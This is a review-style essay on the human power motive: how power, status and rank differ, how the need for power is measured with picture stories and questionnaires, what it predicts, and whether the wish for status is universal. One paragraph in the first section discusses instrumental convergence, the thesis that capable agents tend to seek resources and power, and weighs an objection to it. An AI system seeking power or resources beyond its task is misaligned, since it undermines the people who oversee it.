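# Individual differences in the human power motive and their origins

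## What does it mean to want power?

The power motive is a lasting disposition to want power and find it rewarding. People of similar ability differ widely in it. One engineer spends twenty years trying to become director, while another in the same office turns down a team of five because she would rather not supervise anybody. Psychologists have tried to measure these differences for more than sixty years, using stories that participants make up, personality questionnaires, surveys of values and scales of political opinion. Geneticists and biologists have since studied how heritable the differences are and why evolution has not eliminated them.

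The findings are hard to compare until the terms are sorted out, because scholars attach different meanings to the same words. In *Power, status, and hierarchy*, their introduction to a collection of 48 short reviews from psychology and related disciplines, van Kleef and Cheng (2020) complain that researchers in different fields use power, status, rank, dominance, prestige and leadership differently.

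### Power, status and rank

Power is control over resources, outcomes or other people's choices. Status is the respect and deference that others give a person. Rank is a person's place in a group's order of influence, however they reached it.

A warehouse manager whose staff fear him has power and high rank but very little status. He decides who works weekends, who gets promoted and whom to dismiss. People obey him, but nobody asks his opinion about anything else. An admired surgeon has high status and high rank, but her power is narrow and rests mostly on a skill that patients and colleagues need. Colleagues in other hospitals send her their hardest cases, and when she speaks in a meeting the argument usually stops, but she controls no budget and cannot hire anyone. A rich recluse who lives on an inherited fortune and deals with the world through a lawyer controls a great deal. Yet he has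 no status among people who have never heard of him, and no rank, since he belongs to no group.

Whether the recluse has power depends on the definition. Magee and Galinsky (2008), in *Social Hierarchy*, define power as asymmetric control over valued resources in social relations. On that view, power always holds between particular people and depends on what they want. A manager who hands out places on a prestigious project has power over the employees who would like a place and none over the rest. His power shrinks if they can get something as good elsewhere. A subordinate can also have power over a supervisor, for example by being the only one who understands the software. The recluse's money gives him power only when somebody wants it. Van Kleef and Cheng's wider definition includes control over one's own outcomes as well as other people's, and by that standard the recluse is already powerful,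 because nobody can make him do much. The wider sense matters later, because a person may badly want to be free of other people's control and have no interest in commanding them.

Status, by contrast, exists only in other people's minds. Magee and Galinsky point out that a great accomplishment does not raise a person's status if nobody notices it. Power and status can each lead to the other. A firm may give a respected employee control of a budget, and people may come to respect someone for what he controls, though they may also decide, as with the warehouse manager, that he does not deserve it. The two occur together so often that researchers struggle to separate them, and van Kleef and Cheng describe the evidence on whether they affect people differently as equivocal.

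People can gain or keep rank through dominance, which relies on force, threat or intimidation, or through prestige, which others freely grant to someone whose skill or knowledge they value. The distinction owes much to Henrich and Gil-White's *The evolution of prestige* (2001), which tied prestige to learning: people defer to those they would like to copy. Cheng and colleagues (2013) compare Henry Ford II with Warren Buffett, who has a reputation for steering his executives lightly and trusting them, and observe that both men reached the top of business with opposite styles. *Social and economic consequences of prestige and dominance* (Redhead, Hurtado Manyoma and colleagues, 2025) applies both concepts to social networks in rural Colombia.

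Personality researchers also use the word "dominance" in a second sense. On a standard personality questionnaire, a person high in dominance is confident and assertive and likes to be in charge, but may never have threatened anybody.

### Wanting power and having it

Holding power is different from wanting it. An heir may dread the position he inherits, and academic departments often pass the chair around among professors who would all rather be in the laboratory. Many other people want power and never get any. According to *Interpersonal Power* (2015), a review in the *Journal of Management*, scholars have studied power as a state, as a trait and as a psychological experience, and have measured it differently in each case. An experimenter who puts volunteers in charge of a group for an hour can learn what holding power does to people, but not which of them would have sought it.

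Wanting power and having it also affect each other. Magee and Galinsky argue that power changes how its holders think and act, in ways that help them keep it and gain more. If they are right, someone who strongly wants power after ten years in office may want it partly because of those years.

Some people want power for itself and others for what it brings. Schultheiss and Köllner (2021) describe the first kind in *Implicit Motives*. They write that people with a strong need for power enjoy having a physical, mental or emotional impact on others and dislike it when others have an impact on them. People can have this impact without dominating anyone, for example by giving unasked-for advice, making a memorable speech or placing a risky bet in front of a crowd. The reviewers whom van Kleef and Cheng summarise instead stress that people want high rank because it brings autonomy, wellbeing, self-esteem,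 acceptance and access to resources.

A thought experiment helps to distinguish wanting power for its own sake from wanting it as a means to something else. Suppose a mother runs for the school board to save a bus route, and the council restores the bus the day before the vote. If she withdraws, the seat was an instrumental goal. If she stays in the race and finds a new grievance, she wanted the seat itself to some degree. Most real candidates probably have both reasons and could not say how much each one matters.

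Acquisitiveness is a separate tendency to gather more resources than one currently needs, such as money, land, qualifications or useful friends. An acquisitive person need not enjoy influencing anyone. If the recluse had made his fortune instead of inheriting it, he might have been a very acquisitive man with little interest in other people's behaviour. He would still have had power, because control over resources is one form of it.

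### Motive, trait, value and attitude

Researchers have four quite different kinds of measure for how strongly a person is drawn to power, and people often quote results from one as if they came from another.

An implicit motive is a disposition that works outside awareness and draws people towards experiences they find rewarding. Psychologists infer it from stories written in the Picture Story Exercise. A person writes short stories about four to eight pictures, such as one of a ship's captain talking to a passenger, and trained coders count the references to impact and influence. David Winter worked out which references to count by comparing stories people wrote after hearing charismatic speeches with stories written after neutral travel reports. The resulting score is called the need for power, or nPower. An explicit motive is one that people report about themselves in a questionnaire.

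A trait is a person's usual way of behaving and feeling. Psychologists mostly measure traits by asking people to describe themselves, so the results depend on what people notice about themselves and are willing to admit. Dominance questionnaires work this way, and so do those for the "dark triad" of narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy, which researchers in this field treat as ordinary personality traits, not disorders.

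Values are beliefs about what is worth having or doing. They apply across situations, and people rank them against one another. Schwartz's *Basic Human Values* distinguishes ten value orientations, including power, that people in all cultures recognise. Someone may value authority in principle but be too timid to seek it.

An attitude is a favourable or unfavourable judgement of something, and the relevant one here is about how society should be organised. In *Social Dominance Orientation*, Pratto, Sidanius and colleagues (1994) introduced a scale that measures the preference for some groups to stand above others. People rate 14 statements from very negative to very positive, half of them approving inequality and half approving equality. This orientation (SDO) is distinct from the wish to be in charge oneself, and someone at the bottom of a hierarchy can still firmly support it. To check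 the distinction, Pratto and colleagues tested SDO against two established dominance questionnaires.

A hypothetical school librarian called Margaret takes all four tests. Her stories are full of people who rescue, advise and win over others who never asked for help, so her nPower is high. On the personality questionnaire she accurately describes herself as quiet and reluctant to give orders, so her dominance score is low. She ranks kindness and loyalty at the top of her values and power near the bottom. She also thinks some nations are better than others and ought to lead, so her SDO score is high. These results don't contradict each other, and no single score would show whether Margaret wants power.

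### How to read a correlation

A correlation coefficient, written r, ranges from −1 to +1 and shows how closely two measurements go together across a set of people. At +1, a person's score on one can be predicted exactly from their score on the other. At 0, scores on one do not tend to rise or fall with scores on the other. A negative r means that high scores on one tend to go with low scores on the other. Squaring r gives the share of the differences in one measurement that goes along with differences in the other, so an r of .30 leaves 91 per cent unaccounted for.

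Psychologists commonly treat a correlation (r) of .10 as small, .30 as medium and .50 as large. Among 100 people in the upper half on one measurement, about 50 would also be in the upper half on the other if the two were unrelated. With an r of .10 the number is about 53, with .30 about 60, and with .50 about 67, provided that both measurements follow the usual bell curve. In the student samples that Pratto and colleagues tested, SDO correlated on average .38 with political conservatism and −.54 with the belief that those who have more should share it. These correlations are fairly strong for psychology, but they still allow for many egalitarian conservatives. They also don't show whether one thing causes the other or something else causes both.

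Margaret's mismatch between story and questionnaire is common. Köllner and Schultheiss (2014), in *Meta-analytic evidence of low convergence between implicit and explicit measures*, pooled 56 samples with 6,151 people who had both written stories and reported their own motives. For power, the average correlation was .038, with a confidence interval from −.055 to .131, so the true figure could well be zero. How much power a person says she wants therefore gives almost no clue to her nPower.

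One explanation goes back to the psychologist David McClelland, who held that people have two separate motivational systems, an emotional one that shows in their stories and a deliberate one that shows in what they say about themselves. The other explanation is that people deny wanting power because it sounds unpleasant. Köllner and Schultheiss expected this concealment to make the correlation for power lower than those for the need to achieve (.139) and the need for friendly company (.116), and it was lower. But the confidence intervals overlap, and all three correlations are small. Concealment can explain at most a small part of the mismatch, since people have little reason to hide a liking for achievement or for friends, and their stories and self-reports hardly agree on those motives either.

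### Why the differences matter

These distinctions affect what we can conclude about who ends up in charge. Schultheiss and Köllner report that people high in nPower are more likely to reach the top levels of management in hierarchical companies, and that once there they tend to decide autocratically and to fall for flattery. If nPower had even a modest correlation of .30 with how high people climb, the one per cent who climbed highest would on average have a stronger motive than nearly four people in five. The same distinctions matter in debates about artificial intelligence. Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue the same means, such as resources and power. Some people object that many capable people do not seek power, so capability does not bring power-seeking with it. The strength of this objection depends largely on what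 "do not seek power" covers. A gifted mathematician who would hate to run a department might score low on all four kinds of measure and still fight hard for tenure, savings and control of her own time. She is a capable person with a weak power motive, but if power includes control over resources and over what happens to oneself, she is a much poorer example of a capable person who does without it.

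## How is the need for power measured, and what does it predict?

Margaret, the school librarian whose stories gave her a high need for power (nPower), would have spent about half an hour on the test, called the Picture Story Exercise. She looks at a picture of a ship's captain talking to a passenger for ten to fifteen seconds. The picture then disappears, and she has about five minutes to write a story about it, guided by printed questions about who the people are, what happened before, what they want and what will happen next. She then does the same with another picture. *Measuring implicit motives* (Schultheiss and Pang, 2007), a step-by-step guide to the exercise, recommends at least four or five pictures and no more than eight, because later stories give less valid scores, probably due to fatigue.

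The pictures need to prompt different stories from different people. A photograph of one boxer punching another makes nearly everybody write about a fight, so it can't separate people who care about power from people who don't. A photograph of a boxer staring into space works better, because one person writes about a knockout, another about a break from practice, and a third about the evening the boxer will spend with his sweetheart. One picture is not enough, since it draws scorable material from fewer than 40 per cent of people.

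Schultheiss and Pang advise researchers never to call the exercise a test, to hide the stopwatch and preferably to have a computer run everything, because social pressure from the experimenter can arouse people's motives and distort the scores.

### Scoring a story

Suppose Margaret writes this about the captain:

> A passenger is sailing to Genoa to sign a contract. The captain has heard that the passenger's wife is ill and, without being asked, tells him to leave the ship at Marseille. It is raining, and the captain's coat has gold buttons. The passenger refuses, and the captain argues until he gives in. The ship docks at six. For years people in the port talk about the captain, as he hoped they would.

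A coder checks the story against a list of themes drawn up by David Winter, which *A Biobehavioral Model of Implicit Power Motivation* (Schultheiss, 2007) describes. A character may act forcefully on others, give unrequested help or advice, or try to control what people do. He may also persuade, bribe or argue, try to impress, stir up strong feelings in others without sharing them, or worry about his reputation.

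Three of Margaret's sentences score, because the captain gives unrequested advice, argues a man out of his plans and cares what the port thinks of him. The gold buttons look like a sign of rank, but they don't score because nobody in the story uses them to impress anyone, and coders leave out any image that doesn't fit a definite category. Three images in 75 words come to 40 per thousand words. Coders often make this conversion because fluent writers produce more images of every kind, and raw scores can correlate as highly as .50 with story length. Another person might have made the two men old friends looking for a lighthouse, which would count towards the need for affiliation but not nPower. A person's score is the total number of power images in all their stories. With four pictures that bring out power themes strongly, the average total is close to 7, and individuals range from about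 0 to 14 or more.

New coders practise for at least 12 hours on stories that an expert has already scored, until they reach 85 per cent agreement with the expert. Agreement is twice the number of images that both people found, divided by the sum of what each found. If the expert finds ten images, the trainee finds nine and eight of these match, agreement is 16 divided by 19, or 84 per cent, and the trainee needs more practice. Stories in which neither person finds an image don't count towards agreement. An experienced coder needs 16 to 40 hours to score a study of 80 people who have written six stories each.

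Power seems to be the hardest of the three main motives for coders to agree on. The *Supplemental Material for Automatic Implicit Motives Codings* compiles published figures on how closely one coder's scores match another's, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The average was .75 for power, .81 for achievement and .82 for affiliation. A group of coders disagreed about a sentence describing John F. Kennedy and his rival fighting an oratorical duel. One scored it as power, another as both power and achievement, and the others as achievement. An election is a contest for power, but a writer may be interested only in who debates better.

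### Where the coding rules came from

Researchers arrived at Winter's themes by comparing stories. In 1957 Joseph Veroff collected stories from candidates in student elections who were waiting for the results, and from students who were not running. He built the first coding system for power from themes that appeared more often in the candidates' stories. Its scores predicted assertive behaviour only in some situations, and later researchers concluded that it measured a fear of weakness more than a liking for power. The candidates were waiting on other people's votes, so they might well have written about escaping other people's control.

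Candidates probably also differ from their classmates in lasting ways, so the themes in his comparison could reflect the sort of person who runs for election as much as the state of waiting for the votes to be counted. Experiments avoid this problem because the researcher decides who experiences what. James Uleman compared students who played a powerful experimenter with students who were only participants. Winter added his own studies, including the one with charismatic speeches and travel reports, and combined all the themes into one system.

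In a 1973 study by Steele, described by Schultheiss, one group heard inspirational speeches, such as Churchill's on Dunkirk; a second heard travel tapes; and a third heard a tape about achievement. The first group wrote the most power imagery afterwards. Within that group, people with higher power imagery scores also had larger rises in adrenaline (r = .71) and noradrenaline (r = .66), which Steele measured through their breakdown products in urine.

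Schultheiss and Köllner consider this history a strength of the method, because a change in the motive produces a change in the score. But the experiments show only that a temporary state affects people's stories. A high score on an ordinary day indicates a lasting disposition only if the same person scores high again later.

### How steady are the scores?

Schultheiss and Pang pooled the studies in which people took the exercise twice. The correlation between the two scores averaged .71 after a day, .60 after a week, .52 after a month, .37 after a year and .25 after ten years. Of 100 people who score in the upper half today, about 75 would do so again tomorrow and about 62 a year from now, compared with 50 by chance.

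Schultheiss and Pang point out that retest correlations decline over time about as steeply as those for personality questionnaires. The one-day correlation of .71 is more worrying. Character hardly changes overnight, so a good part of any one score comes from momentary mood or luck. The scores are tolerable for comparing groups but a poor basis for judging an individual.

The stories one person writes in a session agree even less with one another. Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how far the parts of a test agree, has a maximum of 1 and is usually between .20 and .50 for these stories. By comparison, the six questions about power in *Up to You and up to Them*, a January 2026 study of 349 management students, had an alpha of .84. One question was "I would like to be an executive with power over others".

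John Atkinson, who developed the method with David McClelland, argued that alpha is the wrong measure of the test's reliability. People try to be consistent when they fill in a questionnaire, but a motive, like hunger, weakens once it is satisfied. Someone who has just written about a commanding captain may therefore be content to write about something else. Tests of this idea have given mixed results. A different defence of the test has held up better. Schultheiss and two colleagues found that which pictures bring out a person's motives stayed moderately stable over two weeks, even when the pictures were shown in a different order. Busch and Hofer found the same in two larger samples over 18 months. For example, someone who writes about power in response to pictures of couples but never pictures of people at work tends to do so again. This would lower alpha without any fault in the test.

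### Two systems or a weak instrument?

Story scores and questionnaires for power share only about a seventh of one per cent of their variance, based on the pooled correlation of .038 that Köllner and Schultheiss found. Many critics attribute this mismatch to flaws in the story measure. *Social Media Unrest Prediction during the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2020), which relies on a related picture test, reports that critics' main objections to implicit motives include that they are unreliable because they don't match what people report about themselves.

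The mismatch alone can't show which instrument is at fault. Rawolle, Schultheiss and Schultheiss (2013), in *Relationships between implicit motives, self-attributed motives, and personal goal commitments*, concede that noisy measurement can hide a real relationship. The usual correction for noise divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. With the most pessimistic reliability for the stories, .20, and .84 for the questionnaire, the correlation rises from .038 to about .09. The top of its confidence interval rises from .131 to about .32. Noise could therefore be hiding a modest correlation but hardly a strong one, so either the stories measure something different from the questionnaires or they measure very little.

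Schultheiss and colleagues also tested whether stories and questionnaires disagree only because they cover different content. They wrote a questionnaire about the same pictures, with items modeled on Winter's scoring categories. Scores on it correlated with scores on an ordinary questionnaire but not with scores from the stories.

The best argument for two separate systems is that each predicts its own kind of behaviour. The evidence for this is strongest for achievement and weaker for power. In one experiment, people who wrote more about achievement in their stories did better on an attention task, while people who described themselves as ambitious were more likely to choose to continue with it. In a persuasion task, nPower predicted people's gestures, facial expressions and fluency, but not the arguments they used.

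Two other indirect tests that use pictures, the Operant Motive Test and the Multi-Motive Grid, don't agree with the story scores either, which is hard to reconcile with this view. Schultheiss and Köllner reply that nobody has validated those tests with arousal experiments, and that the Multi-Motive Grid resembles a questionnaire. That may be right, but if people have a single hidden power motive, at least one other indirect test should detect some of it. The stories probably measure something real, since rousing speeches change them predictably. But they measure it roughly, so their value depends on what the scores predict.

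### Managers and presidents

In the best-known follow-up, young managers at the American telephone company AT&T wrote picture stories in the late 1950s as part of a long assessment. *Leadership motive pattern and long-term success in management* (McClelland and Boyatzis, 1982) compared the stories of about two hundred of them with the level each had reached eight and sixteen years later. Those who had climbed furthest tended to combine at least moderate nPower with a low need for affiliation and high "activity inhibition", a count of negations such as "not" that researchers take as a sign of self-restraint. The combination predicted promotion among managers in non-technical jobs but not among engineers, whose advancement presumably depended more on technical skill.

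A strength of the design is that the men wrote the stories years before their promotions, so success can't have caused the motive. But the pattern combines three scores, and the evidence comes from men at AT&T, a large, hierarchical firm, in the middle of the last century. Schultheiss and Köllner cite newer research by Steinmann and colleagues in which the need for affiliation, once a handicap for managers, had become an asset. Whatever nPower contributed at AT&T, the value of the pattern's other two parts seems to depend on the workplace.

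People high in nPower may also succeed through social skill. They detect changes in other people's faces faster than others do, according to Schultheiss and Köllner. Ditlmann and colleagues found that members of an oppressed minority who were high in nPower spoke to members of the majority in a warm, engaging way instead of making demands. Their listeners remembered the message better.

Winter applied his coding to the inaugural addresses of United States presidents. According to Schultheiss, presidents whose speeches contained more power imagery were more likely to wage war and to be assassinated, and historians were more likely to rate them as great. The sample is small, however. Five presidents who inherited the office never gave an inaugural address, which left Winter about 35 speakers at most. Only four of those were assassinated, and one of them, Abraham Lincoln, contributes to all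 three results.

A deeper problem is that the power imagery in a speech may reflect the situation as well as the speaker. When Lincoln spoke in March 1861, seven states had already left the Union, and he had to argue that they could not legally do so. Any coder would find attempts to control and persuade in that speech, however much or little Lincoln wanted power. The country was at war within six weeks, and the crisis may have produced both the imagery and the war. Winter has also found that power imagery in political documents rises before crises that end in violence and falls before peaceful settlements. This may be useful for forecasting wars, but it also suggests that the imagery depends partly on the situation. Speechwriters influence the wording too, and Kennedy's address owed much to Ted Sorensen.

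### Drink, risk and illness

Most of the research linking nPower to less attractive behavior dates from the 1970s and 1980s. Schultheiss lists alcohol abuse, violence in relationships, political radicalism and a taste for risky choices that draw attention. A 2015 study of couples by Hagemeyer and colleagues found signs of relationship trouble among men high in nPower who lived with their partner, but not among those who lived apart.

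High scorers who use many negations, which seem to reflect restraint, tend to pursue power in more sophisticated and less self-centred ways than those who use few. But restraint may also harm health. In 1980, McClelland and colleagues found that male students with high nPower, high inhibition and frequent challenges, such as physical threats or fights with the college administration, had more adrenaline in their urine than any other group. McClelland later linked this kind of stress to weaker immune function and more frequent illness.

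Nearly all of these findings are correlations, so the cause could run either way. Heavy drinking, for instance, might lead a man to make up more stories about impressing people. The findings show that a strong nPower can go with self-destructive behaviour, but they give little idea of how often it does.

### Learning from victory and defeat

Schultheiss's contest experiments try to observe the power motive in action. Two people of the same sex compete on a task that contains a hidden repeating pattern, such as a sequence of key presses. The experimenters rig the contest so that one person wins most of the rounds. After the contest is over, they measure how well each person has learned the pattern. Almost no one notices the pattern.

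A higher need for power (nPower) went with better learning of the task among winners and worse learning among losers. Schultheiss interprets this as ordinary reward learning, in which people who enjoy beating someone get better at whatever they were doing when they won, and people who hate losing drop what they were doing when they lost. If he is right, small differences in what people enjoy could grow into large differences in skill over years of meetings and arguments, without anyone planning it.

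Schultheiss and Schiepe-Tiska (2013), in *The role of the dorsoanterior striatum in implicit motivation*, review the experiments individually, and the results are less consistent than the summary suggests. In the first, with German men, the effect appeared only in those low in activity inhibition. In a repeat with German men, it appeared again in that group, but only among winners. Two American studies found it in men and women, winners and losers, regardless of activity inhibition. Whenever the task could separate accuracy from speed, nPower predicted how accurately people performed the pattern but not how fast, although speed and accuracy usually rise together. Schultheiss and Schiepe-Tiska explain this by the part of the brain that handles early learning. A sceptic would answer that when samples are small and researchers can analyse the data in several ways, one expects the conditions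 for an effect to change from study to study.

Two other studies, by Stoeckart and colleagues, give the idea some support. People chose freely between two keys, one followed by dominant-looking faces and the other by submissive ones. Those higher in nPower came to press the key that produced submissive faces. On balance, the link between nPower and learning is the best-replicated experimental result in this field, though much of the evidence comes from one group of collaborators.

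### Testosterone

Schultheiss reports three studies of young men in the United States and Germany in which a high nPower was associated with a larger rise in testosterone among winners and a larger fall among losers, 15 to 20 minutes after a contest. Women with a high nPower showed a rise in testosterone whether they had won or lost (r = .29), and a later study found the winner and loser pattern in the hormone estradiol instead.

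Some early results look too strong. Among men who watched *The Godfather Part II*, changes in testosterone correlated .86 with changes in power scores. The reported p-value of .001 implies a sample of only about a dozen men. The correlation is also higher than the .71 between the same person's story scores on consecutive days, and a measure that noisy should not track a hormone so closely.

Oxford, Tiedtke and colleagues, including Schultheiss, ran a much larger test in *Endocrine and aggressive responses to competition are moderated by contest outcome* (2017). They randomly assigned 326 people to win or lose ten rounds, alone or in pairs, against opponents who were actually recorded videos. They expected to repeat the earlier result in men competing alone. Across the 165 men, they found the reverse: high nPower was associated with rising testosterone after defeat and falling testosterone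 after victory. The predicted pattern appeared in women, but only in the 65 who were not taking oral contraceptives, or about 16 for each combination of winning or losing, alone or in a pair. nPower did not predict how loud a noise people chose to blast at their opponents. When Schultheiss and Köllner reviewed the hormone research four years later, they cited this study for its results in women and repeated the original account of men without mentioning the reversal.

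The underlying theory is also shaky. Allan Mazur proposed that winning raises testosterone, which encourages winners to seek more status, while losing lowers it. Oxford and colleagues cite a review in which 47 per cent of studies found this difference between winners and losers, 49 per cent did not and 4 per cent found the opposite. Such counts can mislead because small studies often miss real effects. Meta-analyses do better by pooling effect sizes. Geniole and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of competition outcome on testosterone concentrations in humans*, found that winners' testosterone rose more than losers', by about a fifth of a standard deviation. The gap was clearer in real competitions such as sports matches and close to zero in laboratories, where most of the nPower experiments took place. A second meta-analysis from the same group in 2020 found a correlation of only about .05 between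 people's usual testosterone level and aggression.

Cortisol, a stress hormone, has no clearer link to nPower. The 2021 systematic review *The Relationship Between Multidimensional Motivation and Endocrine-Related Responses* describes one experiment in which students with a high nPower had a larger cortisol response to social stress, and another in which aroused nPower was associated with a smaller response. Hormones respond to contests, but these results give little reason to think that testosterone explains why some people want power more than others.

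### What automatic coding adds

Hand coding takes so long that it has kept most samples small, but it can now be automated. In *Automatic implicit motive codings are at least as accurate as humans'*, Nilsson and colleagues (2025) trained language models on 85,028 sentences from stories that experts had scored. On stories not used in training, the models' power scores agreed with the experts' at .87. The models also reproduced the results of two classic arousal experiments. When three new coders reviewed sentences on which the models and the original coders strongly disagreed, they agreed with the models 85 per cent of the time. *Automatically Coding Implicit Motives in Picture Story Exercises* introduces another program that also came close to expert accuracy.

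The only test of the software's power model on stories from outside the main collection involved 30 people. *Motivational Computing* (2026), written by a developer of one such program, reports that the program handles idiom and metaphor poorly and recommends that researchers keep checking its scores by hand. For example, it might well miss the power imagery in a story in which a director has the board eating out of his hand.

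*Who We Are, Where We Are* (2026), a study of mental health, uses the models to estimate the needs for power, achievement and affiliation from people's online posts instead of picture stories. Lincoln's speech raised the same problem. Somebody who posts every day about a cruel landlord will fill the text with control and coercion, however little power he wants for himself, and without a common set of pictures, researchers can't see what other people would have written in his place. A safer use would be in the laboratory. Scoring 2,000 people's stories now takes hardly more effort than scoring 80, so researchers could repeat the contest experiment with enough men to find out whether the early studies or the 2017 one got it right.

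## Is the wish for status universal if people rank power last among their values?

Schwartz and Bardi (2001), in *Value Hierarchies across Cultures*, compared surveys from 63 countries and found that people on average ranked power last among ten values. But Anderson, Hildreth and Howland (2015), in *Is the Desire for Status a Fundamental Human Motive?*, reviewed research from psychology, sociology, economics and public health and concluded that people everywhere want status. This combination is odd because status and power usually go together.

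### The case that everyone wants status

Anderson and colleagues define status as something people grant voluntarily to someone who seems able and willing to help them reach their goals. The researchers leave out dominance, saying that few scholars, if any, believe humans have a basic need to gain influence through fear.

They also took four criteria from earlier theories to tell a fundamental motive from a passing want, such as a child's wish for ice cream. Satisfying or frustrating the motive must affect people's health and happiness over the long term. The motive must shape what people notice, feel and do in many situations. People must not want the thing merely to satisfy some other motive. Finally, the motive must appear in people of different cultures, ages, sexes and personalities, although it may be stronger in some than in others.

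Many studies link status to happiness. In friendship groups, workplaces and neighbourhoods, people with higher status in their group were happier, with an average standardized coefficient of .45, roughly comparable to a correlation. When one group of business students graduated and took jobs, those who gained status in the move became happier and those who lost it became less happy. In 2011 Tay and Diener published a survey that asked more than 60,000 people in 123 countries whether they felt treated with respect and proud of something. People who felt respected were happier in every region, and respect predicted good and bad feelings better than any other need in the survey.

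People can feel treated with respect without having high status, though. In a village where everybody is courteous, every villager could report being treated with respect. An experiment in *Striving for superiority* comes closer to testing whether people want to stand above others. Its 226 participants felt better when they alone had high status than when everyone had it.

To study status and health, many researchers show people a drawing of a ten-rung ladder that represents their community and ask which rung they stand on. People who choose lower rungs have more depression and anxiety and poorer cardiovascular health. Sheldon Cohen exposed 106 people to a cold virus and quarantined them for five days. Those who had placed themselves on lower rungs were more likely to develop an infection. The links between rung and health remained in every study that took account of income and education,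 or of habits such as smoking and exercise.

But depression could also make people place themselves lower on the ladder. Anderson and colleagues defend the measure on the grounds that people judge their own status fairly accurately, but the correlation they cite between people's own ratings and their peers' is only about .50, so depressed people could still be underrating themselves. Even if low status does make people ill, it doesn't follow that they wanted high status, just as too little vitamin D weakens the bones of people who have no desire for vitamin D.

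People go to considerable trouble over status, which suggests that the wish for it is more common than their stated values imply. In a survey of 1,500 office workers, seven in ten said they would give up a pay rise for a grander job title. Chiefs on the Pacific Northwest Coast of America competed for respect by giving their possessions away. In Detroit, Wilson and Daly found that threats to status were the most common cause of fatal fights between men, often starting from something as small as an argument over a pool table. Each of these examples has other possible explanations (a better title may help someone find their next job), but there are a great many such examples.

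The claim that people want status for its own sake has weaker support. Anderson and colleagues tested it against only one alternative, the wish to belong. Their best evidence is an experiment by Leary and colleagues, who gave participants false feedback about how many group members had nominated them as leader and how many had accepted them as a member. Favorable feedback of each kind raised self-esteem separately. People also avoid asking for help when they want to look competent, although asking can make others like them more. But status brings better access to scarce resources and more say in decisions, and someone who wanted it only for those benefits could respond in the same ways.

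Anderson and colleagues admit in their review that cross-cultural research is scant. Tay and Diener's survey covers the most countries but measures respect rather than the desire for status. In an experiment that better tests how much people want status, Huberman, Loch and Önçüler found that people in five countries would give up money for applause, though the amount varied by country. The review makes a good case that nearly everyone cares about being respected, but a weaker one that nearly everyone wants to be above other people.

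### How people rate power

Schwartz and Bardi used three sets of samples: representative or nearly representative samples from 13 countries, ranging from 170 adults in Jerusalem to 3,120 Finns; about 14,000 schoolteachers from 56 countries; and about 19,000 college students from 54. Respondents rated 56 or 57 values as guiding principles in their own lives, on a scale from −1 (opposed to their principles) through 0 (not important) to 7 (of supreme importance). Some groups give higher numbers to everything, so the researchers adjusted each sample's ratings to average about 4.

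| Value | National samples | Teachers | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence (welfare of people one is close to) | 4.72 | 4.68 | 4.59 |
| Self-direction (independent thought and choice) | 4.42 | 4.45 | 4.58 |
| Universalism (welfare of all people and of nature) | 4.42 | 4.41 | 4.25 |
| Security | 4.38 | 4.25 | 3.99 |
| Conformity | 4.19 | 4.17 | 3.98 |
| Achievement | 3.85 | 3.85 | 4.02 |
| Hedonism (pleasure) | 3.73 | 3.41 | 3.82 |
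| Stimulation (novelty and excitement) | 3.08 | 2.92 | 3.43 |
| Tradition | 2.85 | 3.02 | 2.73 |
| Power | 2.35 | 2.38 | 2.39 |

Power came last in all three sets, by a clear margin. The order of the values as a whole was also very similar across countries, and in 83 per cent of the samples the ranking correlated at least .80 with the average ranking. The main exceptions were the black African samples and the students from Fiji, who put conformity first and gave self-direction unusually little importance. Power's average rating is still well above 0, so people seem to treat it as a minor principle rather than reject it.

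The power score combines four items: social power, authority, wealth and preserving one's public image. The questionnaire defines social power as control over others and authority as the right to lead or command. Few people would be comfortable calling either a guiding principle.

Later surveys often replace abstract words with short portraits of people, and respondents say how much each person is like them. The European Social Survey (2023) uses two power portraits, one of someone who wants a lot of money and expensive things and one of someone who wants others to respect her and do what she says. In a 2012 overview of his theory, Schwartz reported that power and stimulation rank as the least important values in representative samples whichever questionnaire researchers use. The low rating is therefore not specific to one list of words or to the 1990s, when Schwartz and Bardi collected most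 of their data.

### Respect without control

The simplest way to reconcile the two findings is that people want status but not power. Someone can want colleagues to admire her work without wanting to decide when they take holidays. Anderson and colleagues take this view. They note that psychologists treat the power motive as varying between people, with some seeking power and others avoiding it, and they suggest two reasons why the wish for status might be more widespread. First, people approve more of earning admiration than of forcing one's will on others. Second, status may be more secure, because people give respect willingly but form coalitions to bring down a powerful person they dislike.

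Neither body of research separates status from power. Schwartz's definition of power includes social status and prestige, and one of the survey's power items, preserving one's public image, is closer to status than to control. The item closest to what Anderson and colleagues mean by status is social recognition, which the survey explained as respect and approval from others. Schwartz and Bardi left it out of every score because its meaning varied between cultures. The review of status also includes studies of rank in organisations, where a higher position usually brings control over budgets and jobs.

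Some of the missing wish for status probably appears under achievement, which ranked sixth in the national samples and among teachers, and fourth among students. The survey defines achievement as success by other people's standards and measures it with the items "successful", "capable", "ambitious" and "influential". The questionnaire defines "influential" as having an impact on people and events, which the coders who scored Margaret's story would have counted as power imagery. People who put power last may therefore still value influence when it isn't described as control over others.

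Status also brings some power. The deference in Anderson and colleagues' definition includes complying with a person's wishes, excusing her from some obligations and giving her privileged access to scarce resources. Someone who receives this deference, such as an admired surgeon, has some control over resources and other people's choices, even if she never sought power or threatened anybody.

Power in its wider sense includes control over one's own life, which people rate highly. Self-direction, whose items include freedom, independence and choosing one's own goals, ranked second or tied for second in all three sets of samples. Outside the African and Fijian samples, people ranked control over others and wealth last.

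### Ideals and unpopular wishes

A second possibility is that the survey measures what people think should guide their lives, which may differ from what motivates them. Hunger is universal, but hardly anyone would call eating a guiding principle. Pleasure ranked only seventh in all three sets of samples, but that doesn't mean people don't want it.

Schwartz would not accept such a sharp division. The proposal to include his ten values in the European Social Survey presents them as basic motivations behind attitudes and behaviour in many areas of life. Schwartz and Bardi also list evidence that people's ratings are related to their behaviour, including the occupations they choose, how they vote and whether they cooperate or compete. This shows that someone who rates power at 4 probably differs in a real way from someone who rates it at 1. It does not show that the person at 1 has little wish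 for power, because the ratings could understate everyone's wish for power and still rank people correctly, just as a bathroom scale that reads ten kilos low still ranks a family correctly by weight.

People may also understate their wish for power because others disapprove of it. Schwartz and Bardi reject this explanation, citing research in Finland and Israel in which people who tried harder to make a good impression did not consistently rate the popular values higher. But that research compares people with one another, so it could not detect the understatement if nearly everybody played down their liking for power by about the same amount.

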